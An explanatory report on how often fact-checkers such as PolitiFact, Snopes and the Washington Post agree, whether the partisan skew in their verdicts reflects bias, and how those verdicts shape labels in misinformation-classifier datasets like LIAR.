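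Overlap is much higher when one outlet tries to cover everything. During Donald Trump's first presidency, the *Post* set out to log all his false or misleading statements, and its database reached 30,573 entries. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched the database for 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. They found 77.4% of them, matching statements by topic, a few shared words and dates no more than three days apart. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, by contrast, FactCheck.org had covered 21 and Snopes 8.

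Agreement figures therefore describe claims prominent enough for two organisations to check. Most labels in a training set have no second verdict, and agreement on more obscure claims could be higher or lower.

### How the scale changes the result

The highest agreement figures come from fact-checks of television adverts. Michelle Amazeen, a communications researcher, studied those from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's table *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 advert claims from those two years that at least two of PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the *Post* had checked. The outlets agreed on 95 to 100% of the claims, depending on the year and which outlets were compared, or about three disagreements in all.

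Poynter (2017) notes that Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so "mostly false" and "pants on fire" counted as agreement. Amazeen did this because the outlets' scales did not match. One Pinocchio, for example, did not consistently correspond to "mostly true". Agreement is weaker on graded scales. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites Amazeen's work for a correlation of 0.66 between PolitiFact and FactCheck.org.

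Fact-checkers also tend to pick adverts they doubt, which raises the raw percentage agreement. If two of them each found fault with 95 of every 100 claims, 98% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.79, which is still good.

Lim kept the degrees apart and got a weaker result. The two outlets did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but agreed much less often around "half true" and "mostly false". They gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements and similar ratings to another 22. Allen and colleagues give the agreement figure in the published paper as 0.47. The kappa of 0.52 that still circulates comes from a 2017 working paper, whose abstract appeared in the blog Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*

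The working paper also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", which led to headlines about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on what was true. Poynter went through the ratings and found that neither outlet had given its best rating to a statement that the other put in its two worst categories. Lim had split each scale in half, with "half true" and two Pinocchios on the true side and "mostly false" and three Pinocchios on the false side, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. Three of the 14 were cases where PolitiFact chose "half true" and the *Post* chose three Pinocchios.

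Amazeen's merging of verdicts hid differences of degree, while Lim's counted some of them as contradictions. Engineers who reduce a verdict scale to two classes for training must also choose where to divide it, and that choice determines which class the claims in the middle fall into.

Markowitz and colleagues also found weaker agreement in the middle of the scale. For 109 Trump statements with both a Pinocchio count and a PolitiFact rating, the correlation was only 0.45. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the Pinocchio counts for half-truths seemed random. For example, the *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that "I've won awards on environmental protection". PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

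Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers nearly always agree on whether a statement is true or false. Their 513 statements can't establish this, because PolitiFact had found fault with all of them and the *Post*'s database held only statements that it considered false or misleading. The 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true are a better test. Only one of them appeared in the *Post*'s database, although the search for identical wording could have missed paraphrases. PolitiFact also had no conflicts over truth with Snopes or FactCheck.org on the statements it shared with them.

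*Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared fact-checks by topic instead of by matched statements and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It examined what PolitiFact, the *Post* and FactCheck.org had published on whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and the consequences of the national debt. It found substantial differences in both the questions the outlets asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the three outlets agreed that climate change exists and disagreed about the debt, while only PolitiFact had looked at racism. Some of the discrepancies therefore reflect what the outlets chose to check. Claims about the debt are also harder to check than an advert's claim about a past vote, because they partly depend on forecasts.

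### The 749 matching claims

Lee and colleagues merged "pants on fire" with "false" and found that Snopes and PolitiFact had given identical ratings to 521 of the 749 matching claims, or 69.6%. They then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has categories that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | Snopes can rate an item "miscaptioned", "scam" or "satire" |
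| The outlets focused on different things | 59 | Congress voted itself a 21% pay rise: "false" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | Five people died during the Capitol riot of January 2021: "true" at Snopes. Only one person died that day: "false" at PolitiFact |
| The outlets published at different times | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack: "unproven" at Snopes, "false" at PolitiFact three days later |
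| The outlets contradicted each other | 1 | Ben Carson said illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship: "mostly true" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact |

The single contradiction arose because the fact-checkers interpreted one word differently. Carson, a Republican politician, had written in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and stripped of citizenship. Snopes took him to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought the word could include any American.

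Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely, since only one of the 749 pairs truly conflicts. *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* (2023) describes how two people independently judged whether each of the 228 disagreeing pairs really matched, and how all the authors reviewed the reasons. The procedure did not cover the 521 agreements, some of which may also be pairs of different claims. Such pairs would often receive the same rating by chance, because both sites rate most of what they check as false or mostly false.

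If a quarter of all 749 matches were wrong, as in the test on Lim's data, about 187 pairs would be mismatched. The researchers found 57, so about 130 would remain among the pairs counted as agreeing. Removing all 187 would leave 562 genuine matches, 391 of them with identical ratings, which is again 70%. Removing only the 57 known mismatches gives 75%.

The 59 differences of focus deserve more attention than the single contradiction. For example, when checking a claim about congressional pay, PolitiFact and Snopes both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because Congress had increased its members' office budgets, and Snopes did not. They agreed on the facts but differed over how much credit a false claim should get for being close to something true. An editor who answers that question the same way for years will leave a pattern in thousands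 of labels.

### What reaches the classifier

Lee and colleagues' adjustments make sense for readers, because anyone who opens both articles on congressional pay will learn the same facts. Angie Holan, PolitiFact's editor at the time, told Poynter that ratings are "snapshots that lure readers into longer, more nuanced critiques". *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024) warns that people can draw confused conclusions when one outlet rates a claim "misleading" and another rates it "mostly true", but they can at least click through to the explanations. A classifier trained only on claims and ratings doesn't get those explanations. All 228 differences stay in its training data unless an engineer repeats Lee and colleagues' hand analysis.

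Merging the ratings into two classes increases agreement surprisingly little. When Lee and colleagues counted "true" and "mostly true" as real and "false" and "mostly false" as fake, the number of matching pairs rose from 521 to 556, and 193 pairs still differed. Many of those 193 probably involve ratings such as "mixture", "unproven" or "miscaptioned", which belong in neither class.

If an engineer sorts verdicts into "false" and "not false" and counts "unproven" as "not false", the two checks of the DMX rumour give the classifier nearly the same sentence with opposite labels. Without other information, it will learn to output 50%, even though both organisations may have been right when they published. If the engineer drops "unproven" claims instead, the classifier will get no examples of rumours that nobody can settle yet.

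These differences also affect testing. A model that reproduced Snopes's ratings perfectly would score about 70% if its developer tested it against PolitiFact's ratings of the matching claims. The developer might well mistake the other 30%, where the two fact-checkers disagree, for errors by the model.

Conflicting verdicts of this kind will be rare in a large training set because the two archives overlap so little. The same habits in using a rating scale and choosing what to emphasise presumably shaped the other labels too, but the engineer has no second verdict on those claims to compare.

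### Three fact-checkers and the same 207 articles

Allen and colleagues avoided the matching problem by paying three experienced freelance fact-checkers to rate the same 207 articles, as a benchmark for ratings by laypeople. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring civic and health topics, widely shared posts and items that its software had flagged as possibly false. Each freelancer read the full article, researched what they took to be its central claim and chose "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure".

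All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles. Two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. On average, a pair agreed on about 63% of the articles, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.38. The 63% is close to the share of identical ratings in Lim's data (64%) and a little below the share in Lee and colleagues' (70%), although the categories differ too much for an exact comparison.

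The freelancers also scored each article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability. The correlation between their average scores was 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones. A classifier trained on one person's ratings would therefore reflect that person's individual judgement more on politics than on other subjects.

After a trial round of 20 articles, Allen and colleagues discussed the larger disagreements with the freelancers, who turned out to have reasons for their positions, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation. The articles were probably harder to judge than average, because Facebook had picked out doubtful ones. Each freelancer also had to decide what an article's central claim was, so some may have judged different claims.

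Averaging made the ratings more stable. A separate group of four journalists rated the same articles, and their individual scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. The two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.81. Allen and colleagues warn against treating a single fact-checker's ratings as "ground truth" for machine learning, which they say is common. Some researchers already collect several opinions. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* labelled each article with the most common answer from six professional fact-checkers.

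### Ratings of whole outlets

Many researchers judge an article by a rating of the website that published it, instead of checking the article itself. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) converted six sets of these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them. The sets included NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, a company whose left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist analysts rate articles from each outlet. Another set came from eight fact-checkers who rated how much they trusted 60 websites.

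Correlations between the six sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on which sites are better than others. Some of that agreement arises because some sets reuse other organisations' judgements. The Iffy index lists sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check gave low credibility ratings, and the set that Lasser and colleagues compiled in 2022 combines lists already published by other organisations.

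Companies whose scores correlate highly can still label the same site differently. Researchers often use a cutoff of 0.6 because NewsGuard advises caution about sites that score below 60 out of 100. If one company scored every site 0.3 lower than another, the correlation would be perfect, but any site that the more generous company scored between 0.6 and 0.9 would fall below the cutoff on the stricter company's scale. In Lin and colleagues' data, 80% of the fact-checker panel's sites fall below 0.6, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes's. Much of that gap reflects the choice of sites, since 40 of the panel's 60 were hyperpartisan or fake-news sites, but the sets of ratings also sometimes disagree about the same site.

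| Website | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checker panel | Lasser's combined lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

With a cutoff of 0.6, *The New York Times* passes and Newsmax fails in all four sets. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, passes in two sets and fails in the other two. The label on every Common Dreams article therefore depends on which set a researcher chooses, so classifiers trained on different sets could learn to classify the same text in opposite ways.

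A site's absence from a list can also be treated as a rating. Because the Iffy index names only unreliable sites, Lin and colleagues gave every listed site a 0 and every other site in their data a 1. Whatdoesitmean.com was not listed, so it received a 1, although the fact-checker panel had given it 0.00 and Media Bias/Fact Check had given it 0.11.

Lin and colleagues then built a combined rating for 11,520 websites. No single set of ratings covered them all, so they used software to estimate the missing ratings from the existing ones. They tried several versions and kept the one in which the sets correlated best. This is a reasonable way to produce a usable list, but it makes the combined scores weaker evidence of agreement than the original ratings.

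### Agreement and accuracy

Scholars also dispute what agreement proves. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers' methods for choosing statements and weighing evidence fall short of scientific standards. In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), Amazeen replied that their argument rested on flawed premises, including a sample of organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015), Uscinski objected that Amazeen was inferring accuracy from agreement, when shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

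Whether bias explains agreement just as well depends on the claim. Shared politics probably doesn't explain why two outlets both reported that congressional salaries had stayed the same since 2009, because anyone can look up the figures. It is a more plausible explanation when outlets agree about what will happen to the national debt or how much racism affects people's lives. Uscinski himself distinguishes verifiable facts from claims about the future and about the causes of social and economic events.

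Researchers can test the bias explanation by checking claims themselves. Markowitz and colleagues did this with ten statements that both PolitiFact and the *Post* had covered. Four of the researchers checked each statement without consulting published fact-checks. All four agreed on eight, and on the other two, one person did not rate the statement false because the evidence seemed too ambiguous. They report that their findings supported the published verdicts, but ten statements by one president are a small sample, and the researchers may share the journalists' outlook.

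Agreement also counts for less when one outlet has read the other's work. PolitiFact's article on the DMX rumour cited the check Snopes had published three days earlier.

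## Does a political skew in the verdicts mean the labellers are biased?

PolitiFact gives Republican politicians worse verdicts, on average, than Democratic ones. In *Why Us and not Them?*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) counted its checks during President Obama's first term, from January 2009 to January 2013. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats, and it rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones half true or worse. Conservative critics treat such gaps as evidence of bias, as NewsBusters' *PARTISAN TILT* (2025) does with PolitiFact's more recent verdicts. Many researchers think instead that Republicans say more false things, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

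### Three explanations for the same counts

Suppose parties A and B each make 1,000 statements that a fact-checker could investigate. The fact-checker publishes 100 verdicts on each party and rates 60 of A's statements false and 40 of B's. At least three situations could produce those numbers.

| Explanation | False statements among the 1,000 made (A, B) | False statements among the 100 checked (A, B) | "False" verdicts (A, B) |
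|---|---|---|---|
| Party A says more false things | 600, 400 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| The fact-checker selects more of A's falsehoods | 500, 500 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| The fact-checker rates A more harshly | 500, 500 | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |

In the first row, the fact-checker picks statements at random and rates them all correctly. In the second, the ratings are also correct, but the fact-checker seeks out A's false statements and B's true ones. In the third, the fact-checker picks statements at random but rates 10 of A's true statements false and 10 of B's false statements true.

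Readers see only the last column, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind won't solve it, because 10,000 verdicts would show the same 60% and 40%. The explanations can also combine or partly cancel out. The difference matters to someone training a classifier because 20 of the 200 labels are wrong in the third case and none are wrong in the first two. Even so, in the second case the dataset makes A look less honest than B when A isn't.

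Andreottola and Louis-Sidois try to narrow the possibilities with game theory. In their model, two politicians compete for votes, and one who lacks a true fact can make one up. The fact-checker can check only one of them. A neutral fact-checker who just wants to catch falsehoods will focus on whichever politician fabricates more. That politician then becomes more careful, until both are equally likely to say something false. A neutral fact-checker should therefore find equal shares of falsehoods on both sides, even if one side has fewer true facts to offer. PolitiFact's 69% and 56% don't match that prediction.

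The figures are consistent with two kinds of bias, which run in opposite directions. The fact-checker might favour Democrats strongly enough to want to confirm their true claims as well as expose Republicans' false ones. Or it might mildly prefer catching Democrats, which would make Democrats more careful and lower their share of false statements. The second explanation also requires that Republicans lack a true fact more often and that being caught carries little extra shame.

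The argument against a neutral fact-checker depends on deterrence, because in the model, a politician who is caught loses the election. Real politicians often survive a bad rating. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois themselves cite several studies in which fact-checks had little effect on voters' support. If deterrence is weak, a neutral fact-checker could keep finding more falsehoods on one side for years.

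### The critics' case and Amazeen's reply

*The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) is the best-known scholarly critique of fact-checkers' methods. Uscinski and Butler objected that fact-checkers choose claims without any systematic procedure, so a tally of the ratings can make politicians look more or less honest than they are. They also objected that fact-checkers sometimes give one rating to a statement containing several facts, or rate predictions before the events happen. In their view, fact-checkers who work this way assume that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate about them.

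Critics still make the second complaint. In July 2025, FactCheck.org called President Trump's justification for tariffs on European goods "misleading". An article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, objects that the verdict rested on one economist's remark and vague references to other experts. Whether a justification misleads people depends partly on how they interpret it, so "misleading" is more open to dispute than a verdict on whether a number is correct.

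Michelle Amazeen, whose study of campaign adverts found high agreement between fact-checkers, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler overgeneralised and hadn't counted how often the faults occurred. She also argued that fact-checks exist to inform people about particular claims, and that nobody should use them to work out who lies most. This defends newsrooms well, but it doesn't help an engineer who trains a classifier on their verdicts, because the engineer is using the verdicts as a sample of political speech, which Amazeen says they were never meant to be.

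*Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (2021) supplied some of the missing counts. Nieminen and Sankari drew 66 checks at random from each year between 2007 and 2019 and assessed them against 24 criteria, based partly on Uscinski and Butler's objections and partly on the International Fact-Checking Network's code. Of 846 ordinary fact-checks, 279 (33%) gave a single rating to several claims. For example, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans needed mental healthcare, that Iowa had only 64 public beds for it, and that other states were similar. PolitiFact rated the whole statement "mostly true". The first claim seems entirely true, but the third seems doubtful, because Iowa had 2 beds per 100,000 people and the country as a whole had 11.7.

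Another 92 checks (11%) rated claims that Nieminen and Sankari considered impossible to check, such as Mitt Romney's prediction that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain. This figure is less reliable because the two researchers agreed only moderately about which claims were uncheckable.

Uscinski and Butler were therefore right that these practices are common, at least at PolitiFact, although most of its checks avoided them. Nieminen and Sankari did not report whether the faults affected one party more than the other. They found that every check cited evidence and none promoted a policy. They also found that PolitiFact did not concentrate on one side, but they tested only whether it checked people from different sides at all, so an outlet could pass while checking one party far more than the other.

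### Looking for selective checking

PolitiFact's selection rule makes it likely to check one party more than the other. Graham (2025), in *When 'Fact-Checkers' Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, a hostile opinion column, quotes a PolitiFact editor saying that the organisation tries to choose claims from all sides but checks the party in power more often. This can't fully explain the earlier figures, since PolitiFact checked more Republicans while a Democrat was president. However, Republicans controlled the House of Representatives from 2011, and their crowded contest for the 2012 presidential nomination gave fact-checkers plenty of claims to check.

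*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) tested selection more directly by counting PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the many it never checked. Earlier studies had often left out politicians with no fact-checks. A fifth of the members received 90% of the checks, and Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined.

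Party made little difference to how often PolitiFact checked a member once the researchers accounted for media coverage, leadership positions and other factors, including the quality of the websites that members linked to. Leaders received about two more checks a year than other members, while Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more than Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more. That interval is wide relative to the average of 0.38 checks a year, so a moderate imbalance is still possible. The study also leaves out presidents, and it counts checks without considering which statements PolitiFact chose. Two senators with five checks each would count the same even if PolitiFact had checked wild claims from one and careful claims from the other.

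The evidence of selective checking is stronger in France. Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Both Judge and Party?*, compared the country's six main general-interest fact-checkers, all of which belong to media outlets and have committed to non-partisanship. The fact-checkers were less likely to check people and organisations that shared their outlet's political leaning. This comparison avoids much of the identification problem because all six can choose from the same public statements. A difference in how often politicians say false things therefore can't explain why one fact-checker concentrates on the left and another on the right. The comparison can't establish which of the six, if any, chooses neutrally, and it wouldn't detect a leaning they all share.

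### Looking for harsher ratings

Harsh rating is harder to measure, because two politicians rarely make equally misleading statements about the same thing. Nieminen and Sankari give the example of two PolitiFact ratings. PolitiFact rated Nancy Pelosi's claim that the House had never sued a sitting president "true", while noting that it understated past clashes. It rated Donald Trump's claim that murders in American cities had risen by the most in 45 years "mostly true", because he left out the long decline beforehand. PolitiFact defines a "true" statement as one with nothing significant missing, so the ratings are consistent only if Trump's omission was more significant than Pelosi's, which reasonable people could dispute.

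Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction between outlets in 749 matching claims, so a single newsroom's bias is unlikely to explain much of the skew. That is some reassurance, but fact-checkers could still share an outlook.

Card, Lin and Smith (2018), in *Politifact Language Audit*, used automated text analysis to look for bias in how PolitiFact's articles were worded when they discussed Democrats and Republicans. According to Poynter, they detected no systematic differences. Card and colleagues warned that no established method exists for this, and a fact-checker could apply a stricter standard to one party while writing about both in the same way.

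Newer studies that use models to assess fact-checkers reach less favourable conclusions. *FACTors* (2025) ran fact-checking reports through a classifier trained to detect political bias and found that organisations leaned left more often than right, though many leaned right. It describes the scores as "not decisive". Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, prompted GPT-3.5 to measure how negatively fact-checkers in the United States and India portrayed political figures and parties. They concluded that apparently objective checks can still carry a distorted political view. However, an accurate article correcting a politician will usually portray that politician negatively. The models used to detect bias were also trained on data that somebody chose or labelled, so the same question about bias applies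 to that data.

### The study of 35,014 statements

In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined a much larger set of verdicts, covering 22,561 statements checked by PolitiFact and 12,453 checked by Snopes between 2008 and 2023. They merged the ratings into "true" and "false", counting "half true" and "mixture" as false. They then searched the statements for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians, and found at least one in about 27% of them.

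The analysis used logistic regression to compare false statements with true ones, allowing for the year, the statement's length, the time until the next election and differences between individual fact-checkers. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| The statement names | Odds ratio, false compared with true | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any politician | 1.20 | 1.08 to 1.33 |
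| Mainly Republicans | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Mainly Democrats | 1.88 | 1.63 to 2.17 |

Chuai and colleagues describe the last figure as false statements being "88.1% more likely" to mention Democrats, but 88.1% is the increase in the odds, not in the probability. If 10% of true statements named Democrats, an odds ratio of 1.88 would imply that about 17% of false ones did. The Republican figure probably also depends on how close an election is. As the published equation is written, the figure is 0.74 at the time of an election and about 0.91, a smaller gap, a year before.

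The study measured who a statement is about, which often differs from who made it, so the table doesn't show that fact-checkers are tougher on Democrats. One of the false statements accused John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, of rigging polls. That counts as a mention of a Democrat, although the claim would help Republicans.

Chuai and colleagues counted words associated with anger, disgust and contempt to estimate which side each statement favoured. Such words counted as pro-Republican in a statement about Democrats, and as pro-Democrat in one about Republicans. On this measure, false statements slightly favoured Republicans and true ones slightly favoured Democrats. The measure is crude, since an angry word may have nothing to do with the politician named, and the average scores were close (0.004 for false statements and −0.005 for true ones). The asymmetry in who was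 mentioned is much clearer, and it remained when the researchers dropped the half-true statements or accounted for the speaker's party.

The design can't separate the three explanations. The data includes only statements that PolitiFact or Snopes chose to check, labelled with their verdicts. False attacks on Democrats may have been more common or spread further, or fact-checkers may have looked for them more often or judged them more strictly. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell selective checking from a real difference in the supply of false claims. They say that doing so would probably require a representative sample of all the misinformation in circulation, which nobody has.

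### What happens when other people do the judging?

Researchers can also replace the disputed labellers and see whether the skew remains. In *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) summarises a study he and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

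The researchers then examined the news links that these users had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and groups of laypeople balanced by party rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* adds that the Trump group still shared more of them when only Republican laypeople rated the sites. Fact-checkers' politics therefore can't explain the whole gap.

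The researchers acknowledge that their study doesn't rule out bias by Twitter. Twitter could have suspended conservatives unfairly even though they shared lower-quality links, just as a police force can be biased against a group that does commit more crime. A site's rating is also a poor guide to any particular article. The researchers chose the 60 sites from lists of mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake-news outlets, and people who post election hashtags aren't typical of their parties.

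Mosleh and one of his co-authors, David Rand, addressed the problem with links in a later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025). They used Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections to posts and others vote on them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The researchers examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed.

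About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. The number of proposals alone is weak evidence about accuracy, because people write notes to continue arguments. For example, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful. But notes on Republicans' posts were also more likely to be rated helpful, at 10.4% compared with 6.8% for Democrats. Of the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 13,658 were on Republican posts and 5,911 on Democratic ones, a ratio of 2.3. Renault and colleagues describe this as a ratio of posts, but the totals show that they counted notes, so a post with two helpful notes counts twice. They used two methods to infer party, and the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1 when only one method was used.

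The 2.3 figure combines two gaps. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The first gap could reflect who chooses to write notes, but the higher success rate is evidence against Democrats flooding Republican posts with weak complaints, which should have lowered it. Republicans weren't posting more overall, either, since Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts.

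Other explanations for the gap remain possible. The random sample counted posts, not views, so Republican posts may have attracted more notes because more people saw them. Notes on Democrats' posts may have failed more often because the notes were worse, rather than because the posts were accurate. As Rand points out, falsehoods that divide the parties may never get a published note, because one side won't accept the correction. Those missing notes mean the true gap could be larger or smaller than 2.3.

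Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) raise a more basic objection to this kind of research in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, written before either study appeared. They argue that researchers have no reliable way to establish what is false and so rely on substitutes, such as fact-checkers or ratings of news sites. A finding about who believes "misinformation" may then be about who believes things that researchers dislike. Uscinski and his colleagues suggest describing the evidence more literally. By that standard, Mosleh and his colleagues measured links to sites that a balanced panel distrusted, and Renault and colleagues measured posts on which people who usually disagree accepted a correction.

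Even described that way, the results are hard to explain by the judges' politics. Republican laypeople would have to share a bias against conservative news sites, and X users from opposing camps would have to share one against Republicans' posts. It is much more likely that Republican users of Twitter and X did share more misleading material in these years, so it is reasonable to expect some skew in fair verdicts. The studies don't show how much of PolitiFact's skew is fair, because neither examined its verdicts, and politicians may behave differently from their followers.

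### Choosing labels for a dataset

In the example with parties A and B, an engineer worried about political bias would be wrong to require that the labels show equal rates of falsehood for both parties. If A makes 600 false statements and B makes 400, a fact-checker can reach 50–50 by labelling 10 of A's false statements true and 10 of B's true statements false. The labels would then look balanced, but 20 of the 200 would be wrong.

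Dropping examples until the rates match doesn't correct bad labels either. Suppose the fact-checker did rate A too harshly, as in the third row of the table. The engineer could randomly discard 20 of A's "false" labels and 20 of B's "true" ones, leaving each party with 40 "true" and 40 "false" labels. On average, about 13 of the remaining 160 labels would still be wrong. Balancing may stop a classifier from using party as a shortcut, but it can't show whether the individual verdicts are correct.

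We can't judge whether a labeller is biased from its promise of neutrality either, as the French fact-checkers show. Some of these promises even affect which claims get checked. According to Greene and colleagues, PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, says it aims to balance its checks between the parties. If one party makes more doubtful claims, an editor with that aim has to pass over some of them or check less doubtful claims from the other side.

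Better tests require data that fact-checkers rarely collect. Greene and colleagues suggest checking claims made by a random sample of politicians and publishing the criteria for deciding which statements to check. If fact-checkers also chose the statements at random, selective checking could no longer explain a gap. To test for harsh rating, a second group could judge the same statements with the speaker's name and party removed, though many political statements would still reveal who the speaker was.

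## What does a misinformation classifier learn from fact-checkers' labels?

Hiding a speaker's name and party would help researchers test whether fact-checkers rate some speakers more harshly than others. But engineers who train classifiers on the same verdicts have often included the speaker's identity in the model's input. They also choose how to merge the ratings, which claims to include and how long to keep using old verdicts. These choices can change what the model learns even if every verdict is correct.

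*Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (Murayama, 2021) surveys 118 datasets and finds that their labels often come from fact-checking sites. Most researchers define fake news as intentionally false, but most of these sites don't consider intent. A "fake news" classifier trained on their verdicts therefore learns little about who meant to deceive.

### LIAR and the speaker's record

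In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) collected 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact had rated, mostly from 2007 to 2016. The dataset, LIAR, became a standard resource. Each entry includes one of PolitiFact's six ratings and details of the speaker, including party and past record. Mitt Romney's record, for example, has 19 ratings of "pants on fire", 32 of "false", 34 of "barely true" (an older name for "mostly false"), 58 of "half true" and 33 of "mostly true".

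Fact-checkers base their ratings on research that isn't given to a model trained only on the statements. PolitiFact gave a "false" rating to Nancy Pelosi's promise that "everybody" would get lower rates under the health care law, because a study her staff cited suggested some people would pay more. It gave Donald Trump a "pants on fire" rating for saying that GDP growth is "never below zero", when it had been below zero 42 times. A model might learn from such examples that sweeping words like "everybody" and "never" tend to go with bad ratings, which is a useful hint, although some sweeping claims are true.

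A classifier can also use the speaker's record as a hint. Suppose two politicians quote the same correct unemployment figure, but PolitiFact has rated one politician's past claims "false" much more often. A model that relies on the record will give that politician's statement a lower chance of being true. The record could be a sensible guide to which claims to check first, but it can't settle whether a claim is true. A party label works the same way for a whole group. PolitiFact's verdicts on Republicans are worse on average, and a model that receives the speaker's party can learn that gap whether it comes from dishonesty, selective checking or harsh rating.

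The record can also reveal the correct label, because its counts include the rating of the statement being classified. Wang therefore tells users to subtract that rating. If they don't, and PolitiFact has checked someone only once, a single "false" in that person's record means the correct label is "false".

In Wang's tests, information about the speaker hardly helped. Always guessing the most common rating was right for 20.8% of the test statements, and the best model using only the text reached 27.0%. Adding the speaker's party lowered this to 24.8%, and adding the speaker's record lowered it to 24.1%. Adding everything gave 27.4%, about five more correct answers out of 1,283 than the text alone. That model did worse than the text-only model on a separate validation set. Wang describes the improvement as significant, but a difference of five statements is weak evidence.

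A later model, *DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018), made somewhat better use of sources. It searches the web for articles about a claim and learns a numerical profile of each speaker and website. It scored a random true PolitiFact claim above a random false one 72% of the time without the profiles and 75% with them. Because the profiles cover both speakers and websites, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from judging the speaker.

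### Where "half true" goes

PolitiFact has a separate scale for whether politicians have changed their positions. Wang merged ratings from this scale into LIAR, turning "full flop" into "false", "half flip" into "half true" and "no flip" into "true". A senator who openly changed position on a tax could therefore appear in the data as having said something false. There can't be many such cases, because DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, found only 298 of these ratings in PolitiFact's archive up to October 2024, which they excluded from their own data.

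A much larger number of labels depends on how researchers reduce six ratings to two. Popat and colleagues counted "half true" as true, following an earlier study, while Chuai and colleagues counted it as false. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, give the numbers for 17,856 PolitiFact claims:

| Rating | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2,531 | 14.2% |
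| Mostly true | 3,347 | 18.7% |
| Half true | 3,534 | 19.8% |
| Mostly false | 3,212 | 18.0% |
| False, including "pants on fire" | 5,231 | 29.3% |

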